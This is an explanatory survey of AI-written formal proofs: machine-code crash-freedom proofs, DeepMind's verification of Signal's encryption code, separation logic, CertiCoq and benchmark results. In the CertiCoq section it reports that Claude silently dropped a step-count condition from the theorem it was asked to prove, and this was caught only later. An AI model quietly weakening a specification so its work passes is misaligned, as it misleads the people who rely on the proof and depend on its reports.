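The same model also works for every programming language, since all compiled programs become machine instructions. It covers routines that people wrote directly in machine instructions for speed, which must be assumed correct in a proof about C source. It also prevents the mistake in Bentley's binary search. In the example, a proof about the source code could mistakenly treat count as an integer with no size limit, but the compiled program contains the instructions that cut it to 16 bits.

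Proofs about machine code existed before language models could write such proofs. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced that the proof of seL4 now covered the machine code for 64-bit RISC-V processors. The 2026 proofs were new because they covered so many programs, and because the programs' developers had not designed them with proof in mind.

Autoharness, a tool built by a team at Amazon Web Services, checks functions in the standard library of the Rust programming language. It works on an intermediate form that the compiler produces between source and machine code, so the rest of the compiler remains in the trusted base. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the team built it after the number of specifications handwritten by volunteers stopped growing around October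 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library's tens of thousands of functions. For each suitable function, Autoharness automatically generates a harness that calls the function with symbolic inputs, which stand for all possible values at once, then passes the result to an automatic verifier named Kani. It examines one function at a time, whereas a proof about a fuzz harness follows a complete program from start to exit.

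A proof about machine code applies to only one compiled program. If a developer changes the compiler's settings or compiles the same source for another processor, the instructions change and the theorem no longer applies. This is a serious limit here because Anthropic and Theorem proved their theorems about single-threaded RISC-V programs, statically linked with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Static linking puts all the library code in one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically with glibc, a larger C library that the program loads from a separate file when it starts.

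The bugs still matter to those users, because most of the bugs are presumably in the source code and will reappear wherever someone compiles it. The proofs are harder to transfer, because when C source performs an undefined operation, one compiler may produce harmless instructions and another may produce a vulnerability. A proof about the first compiled program doesn't cover the second. Many applications also call a library from several threads at once, which can cause errors that never occur in a single thread.

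Each proof covers everything its harness runs, including the parts of musl it uses, but a library may have functions that no harness calls. An application may also call the same functions in a different order or with different settings than the harness does. The theorem is therefore a whole-program proof about a test program and only partial evidence about the library.

### An x86 program linked with glibc

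Eight days later, on 30 October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about the kind of processor and C library that Anthropic's study had left out. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes it as the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of a statically linked, 64-bit x86 program with glibc under Linux. The project began in mid-September and used frontier AI models guided by human experts. The processor model, specifications and proofs are all in Lean.

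x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Its instructions vary in length from one byte to fifteen, and the instruction set has grown since 1978 with little ever removed. Much of the additional difficulty comes from glibc. Before a C program reaches main, the function where the programmer's own code begins, the C library prepares memory and other resources. Leip estimates that glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions in this phase as musl does on RISC-V. Even a trivial program therefore requires a long proof.

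The routine strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, shows the difference. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, four of them branches. glibc contains several versions for different x86 processors and picks the fastest when the program starts. The version Zellic and V12 had to deal with is handwritten code with 316 instructions, including 45 jumps and 12 points where it can return. It compares many bytes at a time using AVX-512, an extension that only some x86 processors have. Since glibc calls strcmp while setting itself up, the proof had to cover the routine even if the programmer never used it.

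The proof covers every run of the program, from when Linux loads it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches main ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck before main, though it limits what the program may do in that case, such as what it may print. So the theorem would hold even for a program that always crashed during start-up. One run that reaches main rules this out on the machine used, but it doesn't show that start-up always succeeds.

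The theorem has a number of assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The processor matches the one in the developers' test machine | On another processor, glibc may choose different versions of its routines |
| Linux adds either no code of its own to the process or exactly the code it adds on the test machine | Linux normally gives every process a small set of routines, which are not in the program's file |
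| Linux never refuses a request for memory | A refusal would send the program down paths that the proof does not cover |
| Nothing outside the process interferes with it | Another program with sufficient rights, such as a debugger, could change its memory |
| The user has set none of glibc's tuning options | These change how glibc behaves |

Most of these assumptions are easy to meet on one controlled machine but harder to guarantee for software that millions of people install on different computers. The assumption about memory deserves particular attention because programs often handle a refused memory request badly, as index_lines did in the example.

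Leip argues that the trusted parts will take less work over time. People have to examine the proof checker and the processor model only once, however many programs they verify, and the statement about each program is much shorter than its proof. This seems right, but the evidence so far is limited. Zellic and V12's research preview has proofs about a few programs, while Anthropic and Theorem had handled 239. The model also excludes programs with several threads and programs that load glibc from a separate file, which is how most Linux software uses it. Zellic and V12 have covered a more realistic processor and C library, but neither project covers the programs that people actually run.

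### What a crash-free program can still get wrong

Both projects proved one property of a whole program, not its full behaviour. Suppose a programmer fixed the crash in index_lines but made the routine record i + 1 instead of i. Every position in the table would be wrong, but the theorem would still hold because the harness doesn't check the table. Similarly, a decoder that never crashes could still output a black image for every photograph.

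A proof of crash freedom also doesn't rule out many security bugs. For instance, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (December 2026) reported a flaw that could let the security chip Caliptra run unverified firmware without crashing. A guarantee that a program exits normally also sets no time limit. A program that spends a year processing a short malicious file before exiting normally still meets its specification, but an attacker can use such files to disable a web server.

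A better harness can close some of these gaps. Suppose that index_lines returned its table, and that the harness then checked each entry:

```
for each position p in table:
    assert data[p] is a line break
```

The theorem already forbids failed assertions, so the same wording would now rule out the programmer's mistake. Ruling out a table that listed the same line break many times would take a further assertion. A harness for a compression library could compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the output equals the original input. The crash-freedom theorem for that harness would be a round-trip theorem like lean-zip's, for inputs under 64 MB, and it would apply to the compiled C library that people already use. Such fuzz harnesses are common because a fuzzer can also detect a failed assertion.

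Assertions can't express every requirement, however. An assertion checks a single run of a program, but secrecy is defined by comparing runs. Someone who sees the program's output, or measures how long it takes, must not be able to tell which of two secrets it used. A program can therefore pass every assertion and still reveal a password through its timing. Such requirements need a separate specification, as in the proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal.

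## Security properties of Signal's encryption code

On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced proofs that part of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal keeps messages secret and authentic under stated assumptions. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, wrote the proofs in Lean. People wrote the encryption code. Like the crash-freedom proofs for the 123 libraries, these proofs apply to compiled machine instructions, but they concern what an attacker can learn or forge.

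The code comes from libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption protocol. DeepMind compiled it into a small test program for 64-bit ARM processors running Linux. The program covers sessions and messages between two people, not all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

### What the protocol should guarantee

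Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages first need a shared secret key. Signal creates one with PQXDH, which combines two methods. One is a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which uses a fixed public value g from a number system where powers are easy to compute but hard to undo. Alice picks a secret number a and publishes g^a, and Bob picks a secret number b and publishes g^b. Both can then compute g^(ab), but an eavesdropper who knows only g^a and g^b would need an infeasible amount of work to do so.

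A large quantum computer could do that work, so Alice also sends Bob a random secret through a key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM), a form of public-key encryption. Signal's KEM is designed to resist quantum computers. PQXDH derives the session key from both secrets, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. Bob can be offline because his app has already left the necessary public keys on Signal's server.

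Signal uses a new key for every message. A procedure called a ratchet computes each key from earlier ones with a function that is infeasible to reverse, and the app deletes the old keys. A thief who copies the keys from Bob's phone on Tuesday can't use them to work out the keys for Monday's messages. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

Messages sent after a thief copies Bob's keys need a different protection, because the thief can compute the next keys as easily as Bob can. The two phones therefore keep running new key exchanges and mixing the results into the ratchet. After an exchange whose secrets the thief doesn't see, the copied keys can't decrypt later messages. This property, called post-compromise security, doesn't protect Bob if the thief has installed spyware that keeps reading new keys.

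Signal's current design, the Triple Ratchet, adds quantum-resistant exchanges to this process. SoylentNews reported that these exchanges use a KEM called ML-KEM-768. DeepMind's proofs cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. Libnanews' *Signal* lists the properties as confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises.

### From the security goal to ARM instructions

An invented ratchet, much simpler than Signal's, shows how such an argument fits together. H is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the chain key:

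```
send(message):
    message_key = H(chain_key, 1)
    chain_key   = H(chain_key, 2)        # replaces the old value
    ciphertext  = encrypt(message_key, message)
    message_key = 0                      # erases the key
    return ciphertext
```

**The security goal.** Cryptographers define secrecy as a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The program flips a coin and encrypts one of them. The attacker then receives the ciphertext and a copy of every key still in the program's memory, and has to guess which message it was. A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance from one half:

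```
Adv = | Pr[correct guess] − 1/2 |
```

Forward secrecy means that this advantage is negligible for every attacker with feasible computing power.

**The protocol.** The next layer treats `send` as pure mathematics, without memory or a processor. The proof changes the game in small steps. First it replaces the outputs of H with truly random values. If that changed the attacker's chance of winning by more than some tiny amount ε_H, the attacker's method would distinguish H from random, contrary to the assumption about H. The message key is now random and has no connection with the chain key that the attacker sees. To win, the attacker must break the encryption itself, which by assumption gives an advantage of at most ε_E. For the n-th message in a conversation the proof has to replace the outputs of n calls to H, so:

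```
Adv(protocol) ≤ n·ε_H + ε_E
```

If ε_H is 2^−128, a conversation of about a million messages (2^20) adds at most 2^−108 to the attacker's chance of success. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) describes a framework for such proofs that represents the steps explicitly and derives a concrete bound from them.

A functional specification connects the mathematics to a program by stating how the code must behave. In the example, a routine given chain key k and message m must return encrypt(H(k, 1), m), set the chain key to H(k, 2), and leave no copy of H(k, 1) in memory.

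The last layer, the machine instructions, restates this in terms of bytes and registers. If certain bytes of memory hold k and m when the processor reaches the routine's first instruction, the bytes the routine produces must match the specification. This requires a model of the ARM processor and of Linux.

To join the layers, suppose that the compiled program and the mathematical protocol always produce the same outputs and the same remaining keys, given the same inputs and the same random bits. An attacker who sees only these things then wins equally often against either:

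```
Adv(binary) = Adv(protocol) ≤ n·ε_H + ε_E
```

The lower layers are therefore exact, and the only approximation comes from the cryptography.

Compilers commonly delete instructions whose results are never used, so they may remove the line that erases the message key, since nothing reads `message_key` afterwards. Every message would still reach its recipient correctly encrypted, but an attacker who copied the memory could decrypt the last one. A proof about the source code would not reveal the missing erasure, but an attempt to prove the binary correct would fail if the specification covers leftover keys.

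Proofs about Signal's design alone are much older. Symbolic Software (2026) announced that its teaching tool Verifpal could verify a model of Signal's earlier key agreement and Double Ratchet over three messages in minutes. Verifpal's developer had analysed a similar model with another tool in 2016. Such tools check a description of the protocol, so they can't find mistakes in the code or the compiler's output.

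DeepMind's agents first defined in Lean what each ARM instruction does and how registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes behave. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the agents did this before any work specific to Signal, so other projects can reuse the definitions. The team and its agents then wrote specifications for libsignal's cryptography, proved the mathematical argument about the protocol, and proved that the binary matched the specifications.

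A separate project, Signal Shot, had planned a similar argument using a different method. Slides by the Beneficial AI Foundation describe two parallel tasks, verifying the abstract protocols and verifying individual functions, and a later stage that connects the two. Signal Shot uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust source code into Lean, to verify the functions. Its proofs therefore depend on both the translation and the Rust compiler being correct, unlike DeepMind's proofs about the binary.

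### Hardness assumptions and the attacker's chance

No proof about Signal can do without assumptions that certain problems are hard. An unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ NP, that is, that some problems have solutions which are quick to check but not quick to find. Neither Libnanews nor Tom's Hardware lists the assumptions in DeepMind's theorems, but the design of the protocol determines most of what a proof with numerical bounds would need:

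| Component | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman on the elliptic curve Curve25519 | Nobody can feasibly compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b | An attacker can impersonate users, though recorded messages stay secret if the KEM holds |
| ML-KEM | Nobody can feasibly solve large systems of linear equations with small random errors | Signal loses its protection against quantum computers |
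| Key derivation | Derived keys look random | An attacker may be able to compute one key from another |
| Message encryption and authentication | Nobody without the key can read or forge messages | Individual messages are exposed, however good the keys |

PQXDH mixes the two kinds of secret, so an eavesdropper has to break both. If ε_DH and ε_KEM bound the chance of breaking each, the session key contributes roughly the smaller of the two to the total. Authentication has no such backup. It still relies on a classical assumption, Libnanews notes, so a future quantum computer could let an attacker impersonate someone in a new conversation.

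A theorem of this type gives a bound, so the property it proves is approximate. The alternative is a symbolic theorem, like Verifpal's, which uses a model where nobody can decrypt anything without the key. A symbolic theorem is exact, but only because the model excludes partial successes such as guessing a key or exploiting a slight bias in the key. It is unclear from the published descriptions which type DeepMind proved. Libnanews reports that "contracts and assumptions" represent the low-level cryptography, which could describe either type.

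The theorem seems to leave a further gap, because a proof that relies on a routine's contract, which normally specifies what the routine computes, assumes that the code meets it. An arithmetic bug in the compiled elliptic curve code could therefore expose keys without contradicting the theorem. Separate proofs about those routines would be needed to rule this out.

### People reviewed the specifications, agents wrote the proofs

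DeepMind's researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. Agents then audited the result and flagged about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to check, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), while Lean checked the rest.

The team put most of its effort into the specifications. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers' conclusion that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the study of the 123 libraries.

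The DeepMind researchers also call writing specifications against real code "a stress test for the literature". For example, a textbook definition can fail when messages are delayed. If Bob's phone receives message 7 before message 6, it has to keep the key for message 6 until that message arrives. A thief who copies Bob's keys in the meantime can decrypt message 6, even though Alice sent it before the theft. A specification that guaranteed secrecy for every message sent before a compromise would therefore be false for any app that handles delays this way. The specification needs an exception for messages still in transit, and only someone who understands the protocol can judge whether that exception is too broad.

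Chaudhuri wants people to keep this role. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told *Wired* that the team doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs, which would amount to letting it write its own exams. Studies of AI-written specifications support that caution. DeepMind's compromise still lets models draft the specifications, so it relies on the reviewers to notice what a plausible draft leaves out.

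The amount of text to review is manageable. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but Libnanews puts the specifications and machine descriptions that people must trust at about 26,000 lines, or 0.4 per cent of that. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 130 hours. If "codebase" means all the Lean files, the 1 per cent that the agents flagged would be about 65,000 lines, more than the whole trusted part. A program can trace every definition that a theorem's statement depends on, so agents alone don't have to choose what people read. Relying on them would be risky because they might not flag a faulty definition.

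Published figures for the length of the proofs differ. Tom's Hardware reports just over 1.2 million lines for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the binary, which agrees with the totals in EconoTimes (6.5 million) and ETV Bharat ("over six million"). The short description attached to DeepMind's announcement gives "over three million", which is still true as a minimum but may be left over from an earlier stage of the work. On the larger count, more than four-fifths of the lines concern the binary, so most of the text connects the protocol to the processor.

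The whole process took four weeks, but the team had an advantage from earlier verification of smaller parts of the code, as the researchers acknowledged in Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). Google has not disclosed the cost, so outsiders can't tell whether a company with a similar library could afford to do the same. DeepMind has published the proofs on GitHub, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), so other teams can examine and reuse them.

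The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they analysed, but Signal's code had already received unusual scrutiny. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how Cryspen, a verification company, helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH and later worked on the quantum-resistant ratchet from design through implementation. Kohli and Chaudhuri call their project the first formal verification, by any method, of the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like this one. Given Cryspen's work, the project can be first only in how much of the protocol DeepMind covered in one argument. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, supports that narrower claim, describing earlier efforts as focused on smaller portions of the code.

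### Two old bugs put back

If a proof finds no bugs, that could mean that the code is secure or that the specification is too weak to reveal them. To test the specification, DeepMind took two bugs that Signal had already fixed and put them back into an isolated copy of the code. According to ETV Bharat, the system produced a machine-checked proof in both cases that the buggy version was insecure.

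The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* and UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* report only that flawed older versions could not be verified. This is a weaker result than a proof of insecurity, which shows that the security property is false, because an attempt at a proof may fail only because the agents gave up too soon.

The example ratchet shows what such a proof can look like. Suppose a bug makes `send` leave the chain key unchanged. An attacker who copies the key can compute H(chain_key, 1), decrypt the ciphertext and guess correctly every time. The attacker's advantage is 1/2, the largest possible value, so the claim that it is negligible is false. The proof consists of the attack and a demonstration that it works, and it needs no hardness assumption.

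Lean's kernel already checks the proofs, so the test is mainly useful as a check on the specification. The specification excludes two mistakes that real programmers made, so it isn't trivially true of every program. But two cases can't show how many other mistakes it would exclude. A specification that caught only half of all such bugs would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. These two weren't chosen at random, and because both were already known, the people who wrote the specification may have had them in mind. The test would be more convincing if outsiders planted more bugs after the team had finished the specification.

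The test could also miss a contradiction among the assumptions. Contradictory assumptions imply anything, so the agents could use them to prove the correct code secure and the buggy code insecure. A proof of insecurity that uses none of the assumptions would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the assumptions behind the main theorem are consistent. Showing that would require constructing an example that satisfies all of them.

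### Outside the proof

The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, which displays messages, stores them and makes backups. Tom's Hardware points out that if someone added code to the app to copy messages, a proof about libsignal probably wouldn't reveal it. The theorem also doesn't protect a phone with spyware on it, since an attacker who can read the screen doesn't need to break the encryption.

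Authentication in such a protocol also establishes which key the other party holds, not who that party is. If Alice's app accepts an impostor's public key as Bob's, it will correctly encrypt her messages to Bob so that the impostor can read them. Signal lets users detect this by comparing a "safety number", but they have to make the comparison themselves.

The proof applies to a test program compiled for ARM Linux, so ETV Bharat overstates the result when it reports that the proof extends "down to the exact code running on devices". iPhones don't run Linux, and Android apps use a different C library from ordinary Linux programs, so the versions of libsignal on people's phones contain different instructions. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol, but their apps are different programs. Extending the result to any of these would require new proofs about the binary, although the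 1.2 million lines about the protocol should remain valid if the protocol is the same.

An argument based on equal outputs also doesn't cover timing. Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. Its outputs are correct, but it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this difference can find each byte in at most 256 tries, and the whole code in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries instead of up to 2^128. Ruling this out requires a specification of what the program's running time may depend on, like the leakage description in *Granite*. Neither Libnanews nor Tom's Hardware mentions timing among the properties DeepMind proved.

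DeepMind's theorem, like those about fuzz harnesses, holds only for the ways the test program calls the library. Lim and colleagues describe a bug that such a proof would miss. A harness opens a handle on its input data, reads from it once and closes it. The harness never crashes, but the library can read outside its memory when an application reads from the same handle twice. Similarly, an app that restored an old Signal session from a backup could make the ratchet reuse keys, and the theorem would rule out this reuse only if the test program included such restores.

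## Proofs of single routines and how they combine

DeepMind's proof about Signal covers only the calls that one test program makes. The alternative is to prove each routine separately, for every caller that meets its precondition, and then combine the results. Most tests of how well AI systems verify code involve proofs of this kind.

### What a caller may assume

Tony Hoare published the standard logic for such proofs in 1969. A Hoare triple, written {P} f {Q}, means that if f starts in a state where P is true and finishes, then Q is true afterwards. This is partial correctness. Ordinary functions in Lean must always finish, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, can write the triple as a theorem about inputs and outputs:

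```
for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))
```

Triples combine by a simple rule. If {P} A {R} and {R} B {Q} both hold, then {P} A; B {Q} holds, because A leaves the program in a state where B can start. Suppose a caller does some work A, calls f, and then does some more work B. To prove {Start} A; f; B {End}, a prover needs three triples:

1. {Start} A {P}, which shows that f's precondition holds at the call.
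2. {P} f {Q}, which someone has already proved, so the caller can assume Q when f returns.
3. {Q} B {End}, which shows that Q is enough for the rest of the caller's work.

If f is binary search, the first triple requires a proof that the caller has sorted the array. None of the new work involves f's code, so a programmer can rewrite f completely, and the caller's proof remains valid as long as the new version satisfies the same triple.

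### The memory a routine leaves alone

The third triple is often hard to prove as it stands, because B usually depends on things that f didn't change. For example, if the caller stored an account balance before calling f, Q doesn't guarantee that the balance is unchanged afterward. Listing everything f leaves unchanged is impractical in a language with pointers, where a routine can write almost anywhere in memory.

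Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, solves this problem. The statement P * R means that memory divides into two parts with no byte in common, one satisfying P and the other R. A triple in this logic also guarantees that f touches only the memory P describes, plus any that f newly allocates. This justifies the frame rule:

```
if {P} f {Q}, then {P * R} f {Q * R}
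```

R can be any statement about the rest of memory, provided that it doesn't mention variables that f changes. Take a routine that copies n bytes:

```
copy(dst, src, n):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        dst[i] = src[i]
        i = i + 1
```

Write bytes(p, v) for "the memory starting at address p holds the bytes v", and let s and old be n bytes long. The triple is:

```
{ bytes(dst, old) * bytes(src, s) }
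    copy(dst, src, n)
{ bytes(dst, s) * bytes(src, s) }
```

The loop invariant is that the first i bytes at dst match s, the remaining bytes there still have their old values, and src still holds s. Each pass changes one byte at dst. The two areas don't overlap, so src is unchanged and the invariant stays true. When i reaches n, the whole of s is at dst. If the caller keeps a balance of 100 elsewhere in memory, the frame rule with R as "the balance is 100" shows that the balance is still 100 after the call.

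Now suppose a caller has the text ABCD in a five-byte buffer and wants to make room for a letter at the front. It calls copy(buf + 1, buf, 4) to move everything one place to the right. The first pass overwrites B with A, the second copies this new A over C, and so on, so the buffer ends up as AAAAA instead of AABCD. The triple for copy is still true, but this caller broke the precondition. The source occupies bytes 0 to 3 and the destination bytes 1 to 4, so the two areas overlap and an attempt to prove the caller correct fails at the call. (C has the same precondition for its standard routine memcpy, and offers a second routine, memmove, for overlapping areas.)

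Heartbleed was also a caller's mistake, which a proof of memcpy alone would not have prevented. OpenSSL passed memcpy a length taken from an attacker's message without checking that the message contained that many bytes, and so copied private data from the memory next to the message.

When a program keeps its whole state in one record, its author can list what each routine leaves unchanged. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 use Rocq to write an interpreter for 47 basic RISC-V instructions and prove it correct. One instruction, JALR, jumps to a computed address and saves a return address in a register. Three specifications describe the jump and the saved address. A fourth, the frame condition, requires memory and all other registers to stay the same. Without it, a version that jumped correctly but corrupted another register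 would satisfy the other three.

The agent then proved properties of the function that chooses the right routine for an instruction and runs it. For example, register x0 must always read as zero. If every routine preserves this property, so does the function that chooses among them, and by induction the property holds after any number of instructions. The agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq in 30 minutes without human help. To make a running program, a tool translates this code into C++, and an unproved layer handles input and output. The translation and the layer are both part of the trusted base.

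### One pass of the CertiCoq compiler

Compilers are well suited to this approach because they work in passes, each translating the program into a slightly different form. CertiCoq (also called CertiRocq) turns programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. The 7,800-line proof that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for it is about a pass that names every intermediate result. For instance, this pass turns f(g(x)) into "let r = g(x), then compute f(r)".

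Paraskevopoulou (2026) gives the theorem for whole programs in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*. If the source program finishes with a value, the translated program finishes with a matching value. Lists and other data match if they have the same structure and their contents match. If the result is a function, this version of the theorem guarantees only that the translated program also returns a function.

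The theorem doesn't cover programs that run forever. The usual way to include them is to show that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the source, so that if the source exceeds every step limit, the translation does too. But this pass can reduce the number of steps. As CertiCoq counts them, applying one variable to another takes three steps before the pass and two after it.

Claude at first dealt with this obstacle by silently removing the condition on steps from the theorem it was supposed to prove. The change was noticed only during work on the top-level theorem. Claude later explained the obstacle correctly and gave a counterexample, but couldn't find a way round it.

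Claude was active for about 63 of the project's 96 hours. Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts, many of which just told Claude to continue or named the next task. Humans contributed more than these routine prompts suggest, because an earlier proof about a closely related pass served as a template, a few prompts contained important mathematical ideas, and Paraskevopoulou corrected two proof steps by hand. Claude stalled when it had to finish an abandoned partial proof without following the template. Experts spent months on the earlier proof, but that included inventing the technique, so the two times aren't directly comparable.

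Proofs about compiler passes combine much as triples do. If two passes each preserve the result of the program they receive, running them in sequence preserves the original program's result. Both theorems must use the same definition of the language between the passes. The combined theorem covers only the programs that every pass's theorem covers, so one pass proved only for terminating programs limits the combined theorem to those programs. People have verified a substantial portion of CertiCoq's passes, but not all of them. The chain of proofs could continue into CompCert only if CertiCoq's last pass were guaranteed to produce C code without undefined operations.

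In February 2026, Claude wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines, which its developers tested but didn't prove correct. The tests show that it translated certain programs correctly, whereas the CertiCoq theorem covers every terminating program. To prove such a compiler correct, someone would have to define C and each intermediate language precisely, then prove a theorem for each pass.

### RISC-V assembly from Claude Code

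Another way to avoid trusting a compiler is to write the program directly in assembly. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes an engineer's project in which Claude Code writes RISC-V assembly and proves it correct in Lean. Unlike in the CertiCoq case, AI writes both the program and the proof.

The code implements parts of the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It is meant for zkVMs, virtual machines that produce a certificate showing they ran a program as claimed. Producing the certificate takes far longer than running the program, so the engineer rejected CompCert, whose compiled code is somewhat slower than GCC's.

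The EVM works with 256-bit numbers, but the registers here hold 64 bits, so an addition needs four stages. In the first, register x12 holds the address of the number a, and the number b comes 32 bytes later:

```
x7 = memory[x12]             # lowest 64 bits of a
x6 = memory[x12 + 32]        # lowest 64 bits of b
x7 = x7 + x6                 # wraps round at 2^64
x5 = 1 if x7 < x6, else 0    # the carry
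memory[x12 + 32] = x7
```

If the sum wraps round, the result is x6 plus something smaller than 2^64, minus 2^64, which is less than x6. If it doesn't wrap, the result is at least x6. The comparison therefore gives the correct carry for the next stage. Write word(p, v) for "the 32 bytes at address p hold the number v". Leaving out the working registers, the triple for all 30 instructions is:

```
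{ x12 = sp       *  word(sp, a)  *  word(sp + 32, b) }
    add
{ x12 = sp + 32  *  word(sp, a)  *  word(sp + 32, a + b) }
```

Here a + b wraps round at 2^256. The proof takes 20 lines. The full triple also lists the four working registers the code overwrites, so a caller that needs the value in one of them, such as x5, has to save it first. By the frame rule, everything the triple doesn't mention stays unchanged.

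The engineer reported producing 200 to 600 changes a day and often merging them from a phone. Six hundred changes in a 16-hour day is one every 96 seconds, which leaves little time to read new specifications. Lean would reject a wrong proof, but it would accept a correct proof that a subtraction routine computes b − a when the EVM requires a − b. Proving an addition routine correct also doesn't guarantee that the EVM program calls it for the right instruction, so someone has to state and prove that separately.

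### SymCrypt and the Rust compiler's help

Human engineers have been rewriting SymCrypt, Microsoft's core cryptographic library, in Rust and verifying it with Aeneas, the Rust-to-Lean translator that Signal Shot also uses. They don't have to restrict themselves to a subset of Rust that is easier to verify.

Rust makes this practical because its compiler enforces much of what separation logic requires people to prove. In ordinary "safe" Rust, as long as one reference can change a piece of memory, no other reference can read or change it. The compiler would have rejected the call that turned ABCD into AAAAA. Aeneas can therefore translate copy into a mathematical function that takes the old contents of dst and src and returns the new contents of dst, so the Lean proof doesn't need addresses or the frame rule.

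This method relies on Aeneas and the Rust compiler, and it doesn't cover "unsafe" code, where programmers bypass the compiler's checks. Unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to June 2026 slides on Lean's website. Google's zerocopy team is building a tool that lets developers give an unsafe operation a precondition and postcondition and assume them as an axiom. A caller can then use the operation as if someone had proved it correct, but the caller's proof is worthless if the axiom is false.

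The slides quote Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." They don't give figures or credit AI with the proofs, but they report that the proofs adapt when engineers rewrite routines for particular processors.

Combining many small proofs also takes computing time, because a tool has to apply the rule for sequences at every step. Andres Erbsen, a verification specialist at Google, devised a test program that sets a equal to b, then repeatedly doubles a and subtracts b from it, which returns a to the value of b each time. With Lean's standard framework for automating proofs, the time to verify this program grew faster than the program's length. With a new framework, it grew in proportion to the length for up to 1,000 repetitions.

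### How well models prove functions to order

Benchmarks of this skill use two kinds of task. The model either receives a program and its specification and must write the proof, or receives only the specification and must write both the program and the proof. Researchers call the second task vericoding, and a 2025 benchmark of that name covers Lean and two languages with automatic provers, Dafny and Verus.

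*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results on several sets of proof-only tasks. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on writing code and proof together. Two papers deal with larger projects. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) uses theorems from existing Lean repositories, and *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents whole repositories to complete.

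| Benchmark | Task | Best result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 functions | Proof only | 100% | Yao and colleagues |
| CLEVER, 161 functions | Proof only | 100% | Yao and colleagues |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classic algorithms | Proof only | 93.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| VERINA | Code and proof | 77.2% | Li and colleagues |
| AlgoVeri | Code and proof | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| VeriSoftBench, 100 of its 500 theorems | Proof only | 100% | Lwin |
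| Lean4Commit0, parts of 108 libraries | Code and proof | 22.2% | Li and colleagues |
| Vero, 43 repositories | Code and proof | 62.8% | Ye and colleagues |

Proving a single finished function is now close to routine. Earlier in 2026, the *Goedel-Code-Prover* team solved 62 per cent of the tasks in VERINA, CLEVER and AlgoVeri, 2.6 times the score of the strongest rival tested. By October, Yao and colleagues could prove all of VERINA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, for about $80, or 42 cents a function. Their system first runs ordinary automation, then selects the goals that need more reasoning and the facts worth proving once as shared lemmas. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in a benchmark of competitive programming problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

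Models score lower when they must write both the code and the proof, partly because the tests used older models and required reasonably efficient algorithms. The choice of program also affects how hard the proof is. For example, a recursive function can find the largest number in a list by comparing the first number with the largest of the rest, and the proof follows the same pattern. A loop that keeps track of the largest number so far is just as natural to a programmer, but its proof needs a more general statement that holds for any starting value. Li and colleagues improved their scores by having the agent plan the program and proof together before writing either.

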